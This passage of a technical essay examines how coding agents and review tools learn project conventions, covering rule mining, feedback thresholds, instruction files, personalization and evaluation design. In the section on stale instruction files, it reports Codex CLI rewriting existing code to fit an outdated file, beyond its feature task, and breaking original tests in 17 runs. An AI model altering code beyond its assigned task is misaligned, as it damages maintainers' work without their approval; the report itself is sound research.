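| Compliance with all norms | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Tests, documentation, changelog, style and typing | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behaviour and interfaces | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Tasks that passed those tests and every norm check | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

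Most of the gain came from work that functional tests don't check. In one run without RepoNorm, Qwen added an option to a Jinja filter and passed all 171 functional checks, but it left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires.

Functional success rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but no increase was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.052, or 0.575 after correction for 12 comparisons. The increases may be real, but 121 tasks are too few to establish that. Even with RepoNorm, fewer than one task in ten passed both the functional tests and every norm check.

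A language model judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted norms to be correct in every field. Two people rechecked 140 norms and agreed with each other on 126, and the model's labels matched theirs on 114 of those. The accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the 160 reference norms, or 39% counting partial matches. When a second model approved more of the uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5%, but precision fell to 75%.

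### Testing a review comment against the code

RepoNorm reads documents, configuration files, code and Git history, but not review comments, so it will miss a convention that appears only in review discussions. Its search for counterexamples could still help determine whether a comment reflects project practice or one person's taste.

When a reviewer asks for an early return, the hypothesis to test is that functions with special cases in this part of the repository return early. If 38 out of 40 such functions do, the comment probably reflects a convention. If only 20 do, it may reflect the reviewer's taste or a convention with a narrower scope. Inspecting fewer functions leaves more uncertainty. Even if all 20 functions in a random sample return early, up to 14% of the rest could be exceptions at 95% confidence.

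A prolific reviewer can distort this test, because the code already contains the changes that reviewer asked for. Suppose 36 of the 40 functions return early, which looks like a firm convention. One reviewer handled 30 of the 40, and all 30 return early. Only six of the ten that other people reviewed do. The test should therefore count functions separately by reviewer. Ten functions are too few to show whether the whole project follows the convention, and the prolific reviewer may handle a different kind of code, but the gap is a reason to ask the other maintainers.

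Some conventions that the project has adopted would fail the test. After a recent rule change, most of the older code will be counterexamples, so the search should count only code written since the change. Other conventions can't be seen in the code. KVM, for example, requires contributors to submit a way to reproduce the bug along with a fix. A maintainer should therefore judge any comment that fails the test, since it may not be personal taste. He and colleagues' verdict of "review" would suit such comments.

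### Past reviews as context

A tool can also skip the written rules and show the model how the team reviewed similar changes. The software company Atlassian describes trying this with its review tool in *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history*. The tool looks up the issue (the description of the task or bug) behind a pull request and searches the same repository for similar past issues. It then gives the model the code changes from a matching pull request, the review comments on it, or both.

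Atlassian first compared the tool's comments with those of human reviewers on past changes. Precision is the share of the tool's comments that matched a human one. Atlassian doesn't define "perfect precision", but the figures are consistent with it being the share of issues on which every comment matched.

| History supplied | Issues | Precision, without → with | p | Perfect precision, without → with | p |
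|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 190 | 5.5% → 7.0% | 0.37 | 1.6% → 3.2% | 0.26 |
| Review comments | 204 | 7.1% → 9.3% | 0.29 | 2.0% → 4.9% | 0.08 |
| Both | 220 | 5.9% → 8.3% | 0.17 | 1.4% → 4.5% | 0.03 |
| Both, including other repositories | 245 | 5.6% → 8.0% | 0.13 | 2.0% → 3.2% | 0.40 |

Atlassian also measured recall in two ways, so the first three rows come from 12 tests. Only one showed a significant difference, 10 issues out of 220 instead of 3, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

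That result was no longer statistically significant when Atlassian added history from other repositories, so the company decided to use only history from the same one. The evidence for this decision is weaker than it seems, because the gain in ordinary precision barely changed and its p-value fell slightly, although the gain in recall shrank from about a third to less than a tenth. The two cases Atlassian examined are more convincing. Reviews from other repositories referred to different files, class names and frameworks, and they either had no effect or made the tool's review worse.

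In March 2026, Atlassian ran a larger experiment on customers' pull requests. Authors changed their code in response to 31.92% of comments in the control group, 36.86% when the tool received only past code changes, and 41.90% when it received both kinds of history. With both kinds, the tool wrote slightly fewer comments, but the number that led to a change rose from about 0.73 to 0.88 per run.

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two main groups received roughly 17,700 and 1,850 comments. But the groups may have differed in more than the added history. The control group had 7,777 of the 15,616 runs, while only 875 runs received both kinds of history. Those 875 needed a close match among past issues, and Atlassian doesn't say whether the control runs had one too. Pull requests that resemble earlier work may be more routine, or come from teams that keep better records.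 If their authors would have acted on 38% of comments anyway, history would account for only about 4 of the 10 percentage points. A fair test would require finding matches for every pull request, then withholding them from a random half.

This is also a vendor's account of its own product. A comment that leads to a change is not necessarily correct, and past comments can reflect one person's taste. A reviewer who wrote 60% of a repository's comments will supply about 60% of the examples if retrieval ignores who wrote them, though this affects only that repository.

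### From comments to rules

Most deployed tools store conventions as written rules instead of retrieving old discussions. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Kleene, which reviews code at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. To create rules, Kleene first filters out past review threads that seem too specific or unimportant. For each remaining thread, it hides the human comment and asks a model to review the same change, up to three times. If the model never raises the same issue, Kleene drafts a rule from the thread.

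This test excludes rules about things the model would notice anyway. However, a general model will miss a project's unusual convention and a reviewer's unusual taste for the same reason, so a rule that passes the test could reflect either. Asada and colleagues traced 12 rules to their sources and found that eight came from a single thread and four from two threads.

The rules also contained material that no reviewer had written. Kleene's later comments relied on 56 clauses from the 12 rules. A model compared these clauses with the original threads and classified only two as explicitly stated there. It classified 38 as adding something to what a reviewer had written and 16 as having no identifiable source. In one case, a reviewer had suggested limits on the number of IDs in a request. The rule added that the work grows with the number of items, which the reviewer had not said. Kleene later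 used this reason to object, perhaps soundly, to sending a notification inside a loop.

Asada and colleagues also compared rules with the original threads on constructed code changes. The model raised the required issue in 3 of 10 cases when given neither, 8 when given the thread and 10 when given the rule. In another five cases, where an exception in the rule applied, the model wrongly asked for a change four times with the thread and twice with the rule. Both differences between thread and rule could be due to chance. Keeping the thread alongside the rule therefore has little downside, and it lets a maintainer see who asked for the rule.

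### Counting signals or counting people

Automatic systems need a way to decide when feedback should become a rule. Bito's *Implementing custom code review rules* describes a simple one. When a developer rejects a suggestion from Bito's review tool, the tool creates a disabled rule against similar suggestions for that repository and programming language. The rule takes effect after three negative signals.

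Bito doesn't document any requirement that the signals come from different people, so as described, three rejections from one person are enough. In the example in Bito's introduction to the feature, a developer working alone on an expense tracker rejects a suggestion about how to number entries. Bito advises readers to keep marking unwanted suggestions until the tool stops making them.

In the earlier example, one reviewer supplies 60% of a repository's feedback and ten others supply 4% each. Even if all of them dislike a suggestion equally, three signals have only about a 31% chance of coming from three different people. If only the prolific reviewer dislikes it, that reviewer can reach the threshold alone, and the resulting rule applies to everyone in the repository. Caps on one person's influence in training would not prevent this, because no training takes place.

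A threshold of three people would filter out individual taste, but projects with one or two maintainers could never reach it. Bito also ignores positive feedback, so busy repositories would still lose good suggestions simply because they receive more of them. Suppose developers wrongly reject a useful type of suggestion 5% of the time. If old signals never expire, there is an 88% chance of at least three rejections after 100 such suggestions, even though developers would accept about 95 of them. A rule based on the share of suggestions rejected, with a minimum number of people, would avoid these losses.

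Other tools use different safeguards:

- Greptile's *Memory and Learning* gives an example in which the tool stops commenting on missing semicolons after a team ignores three such comments. But it never suppresses comments about security or logic errors, which limits the damage a mistaken threshold can do.
- Qodo's *Codify What Your Best Reviewers Already Know with Rule Miner* describes a search for objections that authors accepted and fixed, repeated across pull requests. Rules that ordinary team members generate themselves need an administrator's approval, according to Qodo's documentation.
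- Kodus lets a team exclude named reviewers from the comments its tool learns from, and can hold new rules until someone approves them.
- Kilo's *Code Reviews* describes a tool that proposes changes to a file called `REVIEWS.md` as an ordinary pull request, so the team can discuss a new rule before merging it.

Cursor's review tool, Bugbot, learns from reactions and replies to its comments and from problems that it missed but human reviewers raised. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it activates a rule as evidence accumulates and can disable it after consistent negative feedback, but Zhao gives no threshold. A developer can also bypass this process with a single comment beginning with `@cursor remember`, which creates a learned rule for future reviews, according to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation. Zhao reports that developers resolve 78% of Bugbot's comments,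 but attributes the improvement up to that point to earlier offline experiments, so the figure is not evidence that learned rules work.

Rules written by hand can have the same problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied 401 public repositories with rules for the Cursor code editor. In the 374 that kept their rules in the recommended folder, an average of only 1.72 people had contributed to that folder. Those people may have written down what the whole team had agreed, but the rules alone don't show that.

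### Which rule wins

Once a project has several sources of rules, some will conflict. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists contradictory instructions among the common faults in AGENTS.md files, the text files that coding agents read before starting work. It quotes a warning from Anthropic that its model Claude may arbitrarily choose between contradictory rules.

Tools handle conflicting rules in different ways. Bito weighs every guideline file that applies to a change equally, though it plans to let rules in a subfolder override those in the folders above it. Bugbot combines team rules, project files, learned rules and manual rules, in that order. Cursor describes this as the order in which rules are included and doesn't state which rule prevails in a conflict. Bugbot may omit some rules when their combined length exceeds 100,000 characters, and it gives priority to team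 rules marked as required.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe a system with an explicit order of precedence:

1. a rule supplied for this particular review
2. a rule stored in the project
3. a user's personal rule for all projects
4. the built-in rule for the language or file type

By default, a higher-ranked rule replaces the built-in one. A project can instead merge the two, which leaves the model to resolve any contradiction. Project rules rank above personal rules, so reviewers can't impose a personal preference on a project that has decided otherwise. But anyone who can supply a rule for a particular review can override the project's rules. The published tests used only the system's default rules, so they don't show how well this order works.

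Limiting each rule to particular files can prevent many conflicts that would otherwise need an order of precedence. In the Linux kernel, the model could be given one rule to avoid formal function comments in KVM's x86 files and another to write them in files that belong to the tip tree. OpenAI similarly recommends putting rules for one service in a file next to its code, and leaving formatting to automated checks. But if two maintainers of the same files want opposite return styles, neither scope nor precedence can determine which of them is right, so someone has to decide and write the decision down.

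### Whether instruction files help

Instruction files for coding agents are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, an October 2026 census, found a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. The evidence on whether these files improve an agent's work is mixed.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 288 runs on 32 task assignments, divided between Claude and Codex. The agents worked without an instruction file, with the full file in every prompt, or with shorter files they could look up. The study found no improvement in correctness and concluded that any effect was at most 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. Agents usually failed because they made implementation mistakes, not because they lacked knowledge about the repository.

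Later papers summarize an earlier study of context files by Gloaguen and colleagues differently. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* describes it as finding no significant effect on task completion. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) reports that the files generally reduced success and raised costs by more than 20%, because agents followed the instructions closely and did more exploring and testing. Another study found that the files shortened running time. Together, these results suggest that what a file contains matters more than whether a project has one.

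These studies mostly measure whether the code passes its tests, which is a poor indicator of whether it follows conventions. A missing changelog entry or an unwanted function comment won't make a test fail. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found clear gains in compliance but uncertain gains in correctness. An instruction file could be worthwhile for a team that wants fewer review comments about local practice, even if it never helps an agent fix a bug. But longer instructions take more computation to process, and agents with RepoNorm's files used about 34% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than agents without them.

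### Outdated rules and rules the code never followed

Agents' tendency to follow instructions becomes a problem when the instructions are out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` while the code used Python's logging system. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

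The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed existing code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, which broke the original tests in 17 cases. Xu and Wu suggest that agents favor the file because it arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to treat as less authoritative so that text hidden in files can't take control of them.

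Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code.

This remedy depends on the code being right. In all 40 projects, the file was outdated, so the experiment didn't test cases where the code was outdated instead. In Linux's networking code, where the latest guidelines apply even in older files, an agent with the extra sentence would probably copy the old format. Reporting the conflict is useful in either case, but whether to follow the code or the rule depends on the project.

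Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, show that rules that conflict with the code often aren't old. They checked 184 dependency rules, which state which parts of a program may use which others, in instruction files from public projects. The code already broke 33 of these rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Many such rules describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. Descriptions of file locations were much more accurate, with an estimated error rate of 2.2%.

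A search for counterexamples would find violations of all 33 rules, but that wouldn't show that the team had abandoned them, so someone has to record whether each rule describes current practice or a goal. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) proposes storing each rule with its scope, reason, date and the review comment it came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds an owner and a condition for deleting the rule. A maintainer can then check whether the original reason still applies, or whether the only person who wanted the rule has left.

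### Judgement that is hard to write down

Even when a rule is correct and current, the model must still decide when to enforce it. Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments that cited their 12 rules, including some that Kleene had withheld from developers. In 45 of these, Kleene requested no change, though in 27 of the 45 it acknowledged that the rule applied. It postponed the change in 14 of those 27 and concluded in the other 13 that the code already achieved the rule's purpose. For example, one rule required developers to move repeated code into a shared definition. Kleene found such a repetition but let it stand because a note in the code and a linked issue already recorded it, although the rule made no exception for recorded repetitions.

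More detailed rules could cover some of these cases, but people may not agree on what the rules mean. When one of the researchers and a language model independently classified 80 rules, they agreed fairly well on the subject of each rule (kappa 0.67). They agreed much less (kappa 0.17 to 0.35) on how general a rule was, how specific its instructions were, how far a reviewer had to look to apply it, and how closely it was tied to one technology.

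## Choosing whose standard to learn and testing the choice

Whether a model gets conventions through training or from a file of rules, the developer has to decide whose standard counts as correct: that of the individual reviewer, the team that owns part of the code, the repository as a whole, or everyone who reviews code. No study seems to compare all four on code review, so the evidence here comes mostly from code completion, coding agents and arguments about chat.

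### Reviewer, team, repository or everyone

| Unit | What its standard can express | Data | Who bears the cost when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One person's taste and strictness | 13 comments on average | Colleagues who maintain the code afterwards |
| Team | Rules for part of a repository, such as KVM's on function comments | Varies | Contributors whose changes cross into another team's files |
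| Repository | Conventions that hold throughout a project | 270 comments on average | Teams in the project that have their own rules |
| Everyone | Defects that almost any project would want fixed | 141,259 comments in total | Projects with unusual conventions, and their contributors |

The counts come from the traceable part of CodeReviewer, which doesn't identify teams, so a team's data could range from a few comments to most of the comments in a repository.

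Some of these problems are easier to notice than others. If a pooled model recommends early returns in a project that uses a single exit point, the maintainer will reject the change and the contributor will complain. If a model writes code to suit the reviewer's taste, the reviewer will be happy, and the people who have trouble with the code may not open the file for another year. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which unit works best.

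A universal standard can still leave room for local conventions. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method from the technology company Xiaomi that applies the same five criteria to every repository. A grading model compares several solutions to a task and ranks those that pass the tests. Its initial ranking weights the suitability of the approach at 30%, precision at 25%, keeping the change small at 20%, avoiding side effects at 15%, and consistency with the existing code at 10%. The grader can read the repository, so what counts as consistent differs from project to project.

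With these weights, scoring 1 instead of 5 for consistency lowers a solution's total by 0.4 points, while scoring 3 instead of 5 for its approach lowers it by 0.6. But ignoring conventions can matter more than the loss of 0.4 points, because a solution needs at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion to reach the top tier.

After 28 training steps, a model trained this way solved 62.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, compared with 50.2% for a model rewarded only for passing tests. The second model's performance had already been falling for several steps. Dong and colleagues also found that the first model wrote better code, but another language model judged the quality using the same five criteria. Maintainers might have ranked the solutions differently.

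### The case for personalized preferences

The opposite position is that models should learn what each individual wants. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for it mainly with examples from chat. The argument has six steps:

1. People legitimately want different things. One reader prefers a short definition and another a detailed explanation with examples, and neither is mistaken.
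2. No way of combining different preferences is neutral. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, as Gârbacea acknowledges.
3. In practice, combining preferences favours the majority. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model becomes direct. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style is badly served on all three.
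4. Personalization helps these people without making anyone else worse off.
5. It is practical, because a shared model can adapt to a user through a small set of extra parameters or through examples in the prompt.
6. Its dangers, such as manipulation and filter bubbles, are manageable if some behaviour stays the same for everyone. Gârbacea would keep behaviour universal if it affects other people, and personalize it if it mainly affects the user.

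The first two steps also apply to code review. Two projects can reasonably want opposite return styles, and a developer who pools their reviews has to favour one style.

In support of the third step, Gârbacea overstates the limits of a pooled reward by claiming that it cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. Near-unanimous agreement gives one version a large lead, while an even split gives neither a lead, so the reward does distinguish them. The actual limitation is that it cannot distinguish two equally large groups with firm, opposite preferences from a population that doesn't care, because both produce a lead of zero.

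Gârbacea also considers the objection that shared standards give people consistent expectations and make models easier to audit. She replies that accuracy and safety can be universal while style varies. Whether this reply holds for code depends on whether style affects anyone besides the user.

### Why merged code is different

For most merged code, it is sensible to keep the style standard the same within a project and let it vary between projects. Usually only the person who asks a chatbot a question has to read the answer, but merged code has many later readers, so its style affects other people. By Gârbacea's own criterion, code style should therefore not depend on the individual user, although the paper lists style and format as clearly appropriate to personalize. A universal code style would also be wrong, because projects differ.

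The argument fails at its fourth step, the claim that personalization makes nobody worse off. Suppose 60% of a repository's functions go to reviewers who like early returns and 40% to reviewers who like a single exit point. A model that fits each function to its reviewer satisfies reviewers 95% of the time, but two functions picked at random have a 48% chance of following different styles. If functions later pass to other reviewers at random, 48% will reach someone who prefers the other style. A model that acted on each new reviewer's preference would keep rewriting code that already works. An evaluation based only on reviewers' verdicts would not detect this problem.

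Personalization is still useful for help that stays with one person. A model can explain a failing test at length to a newcomer and in one line to a maintainer, or write a throwaway script in whatever style its user likes. Names, tests and error handling in merged code should follow the project's conventions, and so should commit messages, since other people will search them later.

The change a review comment asks for should follow the project's standard, but the comment's tone and level of detail can suit the author. A setting that hides minor comments affects the project as well as the author, because the code the author leaves unchanged becomes part of the project.

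### Training on a developer's code or an organization's

The completion results for Code Llama come from a larger study of 136 developers. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) selected 100 of the most active developers at Apache and 36 at Spring. Their main experiments used a small, 60-million-parameter version of T5, an older type of language model. They first trained it on Java code from more than 2,000 open-source projects, none from the organization under test.

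The researchers then made two specialized models for each developer. They trained one further on that developer's earlier code, and the other on code by all the selected developers in the same organization, up to the same date. Each model filled in the missing end of a line or short block that the developer had added. The researchers tested the models on each developer's 500 most recent examples and again counted exact matches.

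| Compared with the general model | Apache, 100 developers | Spring, 36 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Own code: developers with better results | 76 (33 significant) | 30 (8 significant) |
| Own code: average gain, in percentage points | 5.37 | 1.77 |
| Organization's code: developers with better results | 93 (70 significant) | 35 (17 significant) |
| Organization's code: average gain, in percentage points | 7.84 | 2.84 |

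These averages include only the developers whose results improved, though this makes little difference for organization training. Across all 36 Spring developers, the average gain was 2.73 points. A few very large gains affect the averages more. At Apache, the median gain from organization training was only 4 points, but one developer's exact matches rose from 23.6% to 75.8%. Giagnorio and colleagues found that developers with large gains had written a lot of repetitive code specific to their projects. In one case, the specialized model correctly called a function named `readProperty`, as similar code in the project did, which reflects knowledge of the code base rather than of anyone's taste.

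Organization training also had much more data. Developers had between 1,000 and 46,600 training examples of their own, while the organization sets had between 17,600 and 908,000. To separate quantity from relevance, the researchers ran two further comparisons for 20 developers:

- They cut the organization's data to the same size as the developer's. The developer's own code then did significantly better for five people and significantly worse for none. Its average advantage was 1.7 points.
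- They gave the general model as much extra Java code from unrelated projects as the organization set contained. The organization's code did significantly better for 12 people and significantly worse for none.

An example from the developer's own work is therefore more useful for training than one from a colleague, but colleagues supply so many more examples that a model trained on the organization's data usually does better. The comparison isn't purely between individuals and groups, because the organization's data included the developer's own code. It also didn't include a model trained on a single repository. The Apache data came from 1,161 repositories, and a model trained on just the relevant one might have done better than either the developer's model or the organization's.

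The trade-off between relevance and quantity should also apply to code review, where it probably favours the larger unit even more. The study required at least 1,000 training examples per developer, but the average reviewer in CodeReviewer left 13 comments.

The size of the gains probably won't carry over to code review. A completion test counts whatever the developer wrote next as correct, so a model that repeats a developer's bad habit is scored as correct. In review, the reviewer applies a standard to someone else's code. Exact-match scoring also rewards a model for knowing a project's function names, which current coding agents can look up in the repository.

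### Choosing what to hold out

The right way to divide review data into training and test sets depends on how developers intend to use the model.

| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Helping reviewers the model already knows | Their most recent comments |
| Helping new reviewers in a known project | All comments by some of the reviewers |
| Helping a new project | Whole repositories |
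| Continuing to work as conventions change | Everything after a given date |

A model that has to do all four needs all four tests. Holding out whole reviewers applies Geva and colleagues' advice to code review.

Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that several comments on one change can end up on both sides. If two reviewers object to the same `return null`, training on the first comment makes the second unfairly easy to predict. The survey also recommends splitting by time, because code that developed together is closely related.

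*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured how much it matters how the data is split in a different task, predicting which lines of code developers will remove. It used concordance, which is roughly the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the data by file, about 0.75 when they split it by commit, and 0.72 when they tested on a later period. Most of the drop came from keeping lines from the same commit together. Results for later periods ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cutoff dates, so a single cutoff could have been misleading.

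For tests across time, the model's other sources of information need the same cutoff. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) freezes a repository at one date, builds the system's knowledge only from what existed by then, and tests the system on pull requests merged afterwards. A review tool that retrieves past comments or reads a rules file would need those sources as they stood on the cutoff date.

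Even then, the test won't stay valid indefinitely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that later models can train on the held-out period once it is public, and that a model provider may have seen material before its public release. Evaluators therefore need to keep collecting new examples and decide separately for each model which ones are recent enough to test it.

Results may be worse on a later period because the project changed its rules, rather than because the earlier score was inflated. Developers can check this by looking separately at results on subjects where the project's written conventions stayed the same.

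### How a random split hides memorized taste

Suppose a project has no rule on whether to use early returns or a single exit point. Ten reviewers each look after one folder and supply 100 comparisons between the two styles. Seven prefer early returns and three prefer a single exit, and each reviewer chooses their preferred style 95% of the time.

One model memorizes which style goes with each folder, and another always chooses early returns. If the developer assigns comparisons to the training and test sets at random, every reviewer appears in both sets, and the memorizing model is right 95% of the time, compared with 68% for the other.

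| Test | Model that memorizes folders | Model that always chooses early returns |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 95% | 68% |
| Each reviewer held out in turn | 68% | 68% |

Holding out a reviewer also removes the only examples from that folder, so the memorizing model defaults to the most common preference among the other nine reviewers, which is always early returns. Its 27-point advantage came entirely from memorizing the preferences of reviewers in its training data.

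The 95% is a fair estimate if the same ten people will always look after the same folders, but it is badly wrong for a new reviewer or for a folder that someone else takes over.

This test alone can't show whether the model memorized a reviewer's taste or the folder's convention. To tell these apart, the developer needs folders with at least two reviewers, so that one can stay in the training data while the other is held out. If the folder has a convention, the model should still be right about 95% of the time on the held-out reviewer. If the model memorized the training reviewer's taste and the held-out reviewer is a random choice from the other nine, accuracy falls to about 53%.

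### The worst repository and the human ceiling

In the example, the average of 68% also hides a large difference between reviewers. When tested on held-out reviewers, both models are right 95% of the time for seven of them and 5% for the other three. Repositories can differ in the same way. If a model is right 80% of the time in 19 repositories and 20% in one, the average is 77%, which looks fine unless the developer also reports the result for the worst repository.

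A repository's score can be the lowest by chance, so developers should interpret it cautiously. If a model is 80% accurate on every repository and each of 20 repositories supplies 25 test comparisons, the lowest score will still be about 64% on average. Developers should report the number of comparisons and an uncertainty interval alongside the lowest score, then test that repository again on new data.

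Scores are also hard to compare when people in some repositories agree more than in others. The noise ceiling offers a way to adjust for this. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $b$ is the accuracy from always giving the most common verdict, and $C$ is the ceiling, then

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{a-b}{C-b}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 70% in two repositories. In the first, the model reaches 76% and the ceiling is 80%, so it has achieved 60% of the possible improvement. In the second, it scores higher, at 78%, but the ceiling is 95%, so it has achieved only 32% of the possible improvement.

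After adjusting for noise in maintainers' decisions, METR (2026) still found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback.

The ceiling must come from the unit whose standard the model is meant to learn. In the earlier example of repositories A and B, a model that isn't given the repositories' names can score at most 59%, and a pooled reward scores exactly that. Normalizing by 59% would give the pooled reward a perfect score, even though the ceiling within each repository is 95%.

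### How FrontierCode 2.0 defines a mergeable change

*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would merge a model's code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for repositories they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The new version covers 55% more repositories than the first and has 43% more blocking criteria, which are conditions a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it.

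Version 2.0 largely keeps the original method, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe in detail:

1. The maintainer writes the criteria, decides which ones are blocking, and gives each a weight.
2. The maintainer tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid alternative to check that the criteria aren't too narrow.
3. The maintainer writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores are spread out.
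4. An experienced contributor who leads a group of task authors reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher.

Automated tests check most aspects of correctness, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion; otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. When Cognition released version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%.

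The standard is deliberately stricter than the one the projects applied when merging code. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the original pull request. Cognition attributes this to closer checking, which often revealed cases missed in the original code. Each task therefore measures what a maintainer would accept after many hours of thought and discussion with people outside the project, which is much more time than an ordinary review takes.

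The method doesn't have a second maintainer of the same repository independently decide what should block a merge. Lu and colleagues recognize that designing the criteria is subjective, and their reviewers can catch unclear or unfair criteria. But a reviewer from outside the project may not know that another maintainer would disagree.

One of their examples shows why this could matter. The task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function could separate the lines. That objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have accepted the code and suggested the improvement for later, and the solution would then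 have received a positive score instead of zero.

Small differences of this kind add up. If a task has five blocking criteria and a second maintainer has an independent 10% chance of waiving each one, there is a 41% chance that they would waive at least one. Cognition could measure this by asking a second maintainer to classify the criteria without seeing the first maintainer's choices. It could then report one score using all the blocking criteria and another using only those both maintainers consider blocking.

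### Who may settle a dispute

A maintainer who writes a FrontierCode task decides on behalf of the project, which is reasonable if the project has given them that authority. The same question of authority arises when a developer prepares contradictory reviews for training.

Evidence should settle disputes about whether code works. If a test reproduces the crash a reviewer predicted, that reviewer was right, whatever their rank. For disputes about conventions, the project's written rules come first, as in Google's procedure for style disputes, followed by the judgment of the maintainers of the affected files. Nobody has authority over two independent projects, so when their conventions conflict, the training data should keep both and label each with its project.

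Neither the people training the model nor a majority of reviewers from other projects has authority over a project's conventions. But a developer who pools review data across projects still decides which of the conflicting conventions the model learns, usually without noticing.

A merge decision settles what happens to one change, but not necessarily the reviewers' disagreement. The reason for the decision may be an approaching release or a fix that someone had already made elsewhere. The record should therefore include who made the decision, which files it covers and why it was made. It should also use reviewers' final positions, because reviewers sometimes withdraw objections that turn out to be mistaken.

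Gârbacea argues that people should set the limits of personalization through open deliberation and be able to challenge them later, much as legal systems operate despite disagreements over values. A project can do this with a pull request to its contribution guide. The discussion shows who agreed, and anyone who objects later can propose another change.

### Disputes that nobody has settled

Sometimes two maintainers have equal authority over the same files and never resolve their disagreement. If the developer trains a model on all their comparisons, it will learn the standard of whichever maintainer reviews more code.

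Leaving the dispute out prevents this, but it doesn't make the reward model neutral, because the model still scores each version based on what it learned from other comparisons. It may have learned to score shorter code higher, for example, and one return style is often shorter. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model that uses both styles equally often, an accidental lead of 0.2 in reward would be enough for the trained model to choose that style 88% of the time.

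Recording the dispute as a tie is safer, because it trains the reward model to give both versions the same score. Dong and colleagues similarly give two solutions the same quality weight when their grader can't justify ranking one above the other. Their ties result from inconclusive evidence rather than disputes between maintainers, but the same treatment would suit both cases.

A tie also has a drawback, because a model that started out using both styles equally would continue to mix them. An instruction to match the surrounding code would make each file consistent without favoring either maintainer's style. For new files, the model could ask which style to use.

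Developers should also check that reviewers actually disagreed before removing a review with opposing scores or recording it as a tie. Judging by the OpenStack and Qt reviews, removing every such review would mostly discard cases where one reviewer found a problem that the other missed.

The test set should also include real disputes, scored separately. That score should depend on how close the model's predicted probability is to the actual split among maintainers, or on whether its review marks the question as undecided by the project. A model that confidently picks a side should not get full marks because the reviewer on record happened to agree. If the maintainers later adopt a rule, the developer can use it to relabel the old comparisons, but only if the disputes are still in the data.
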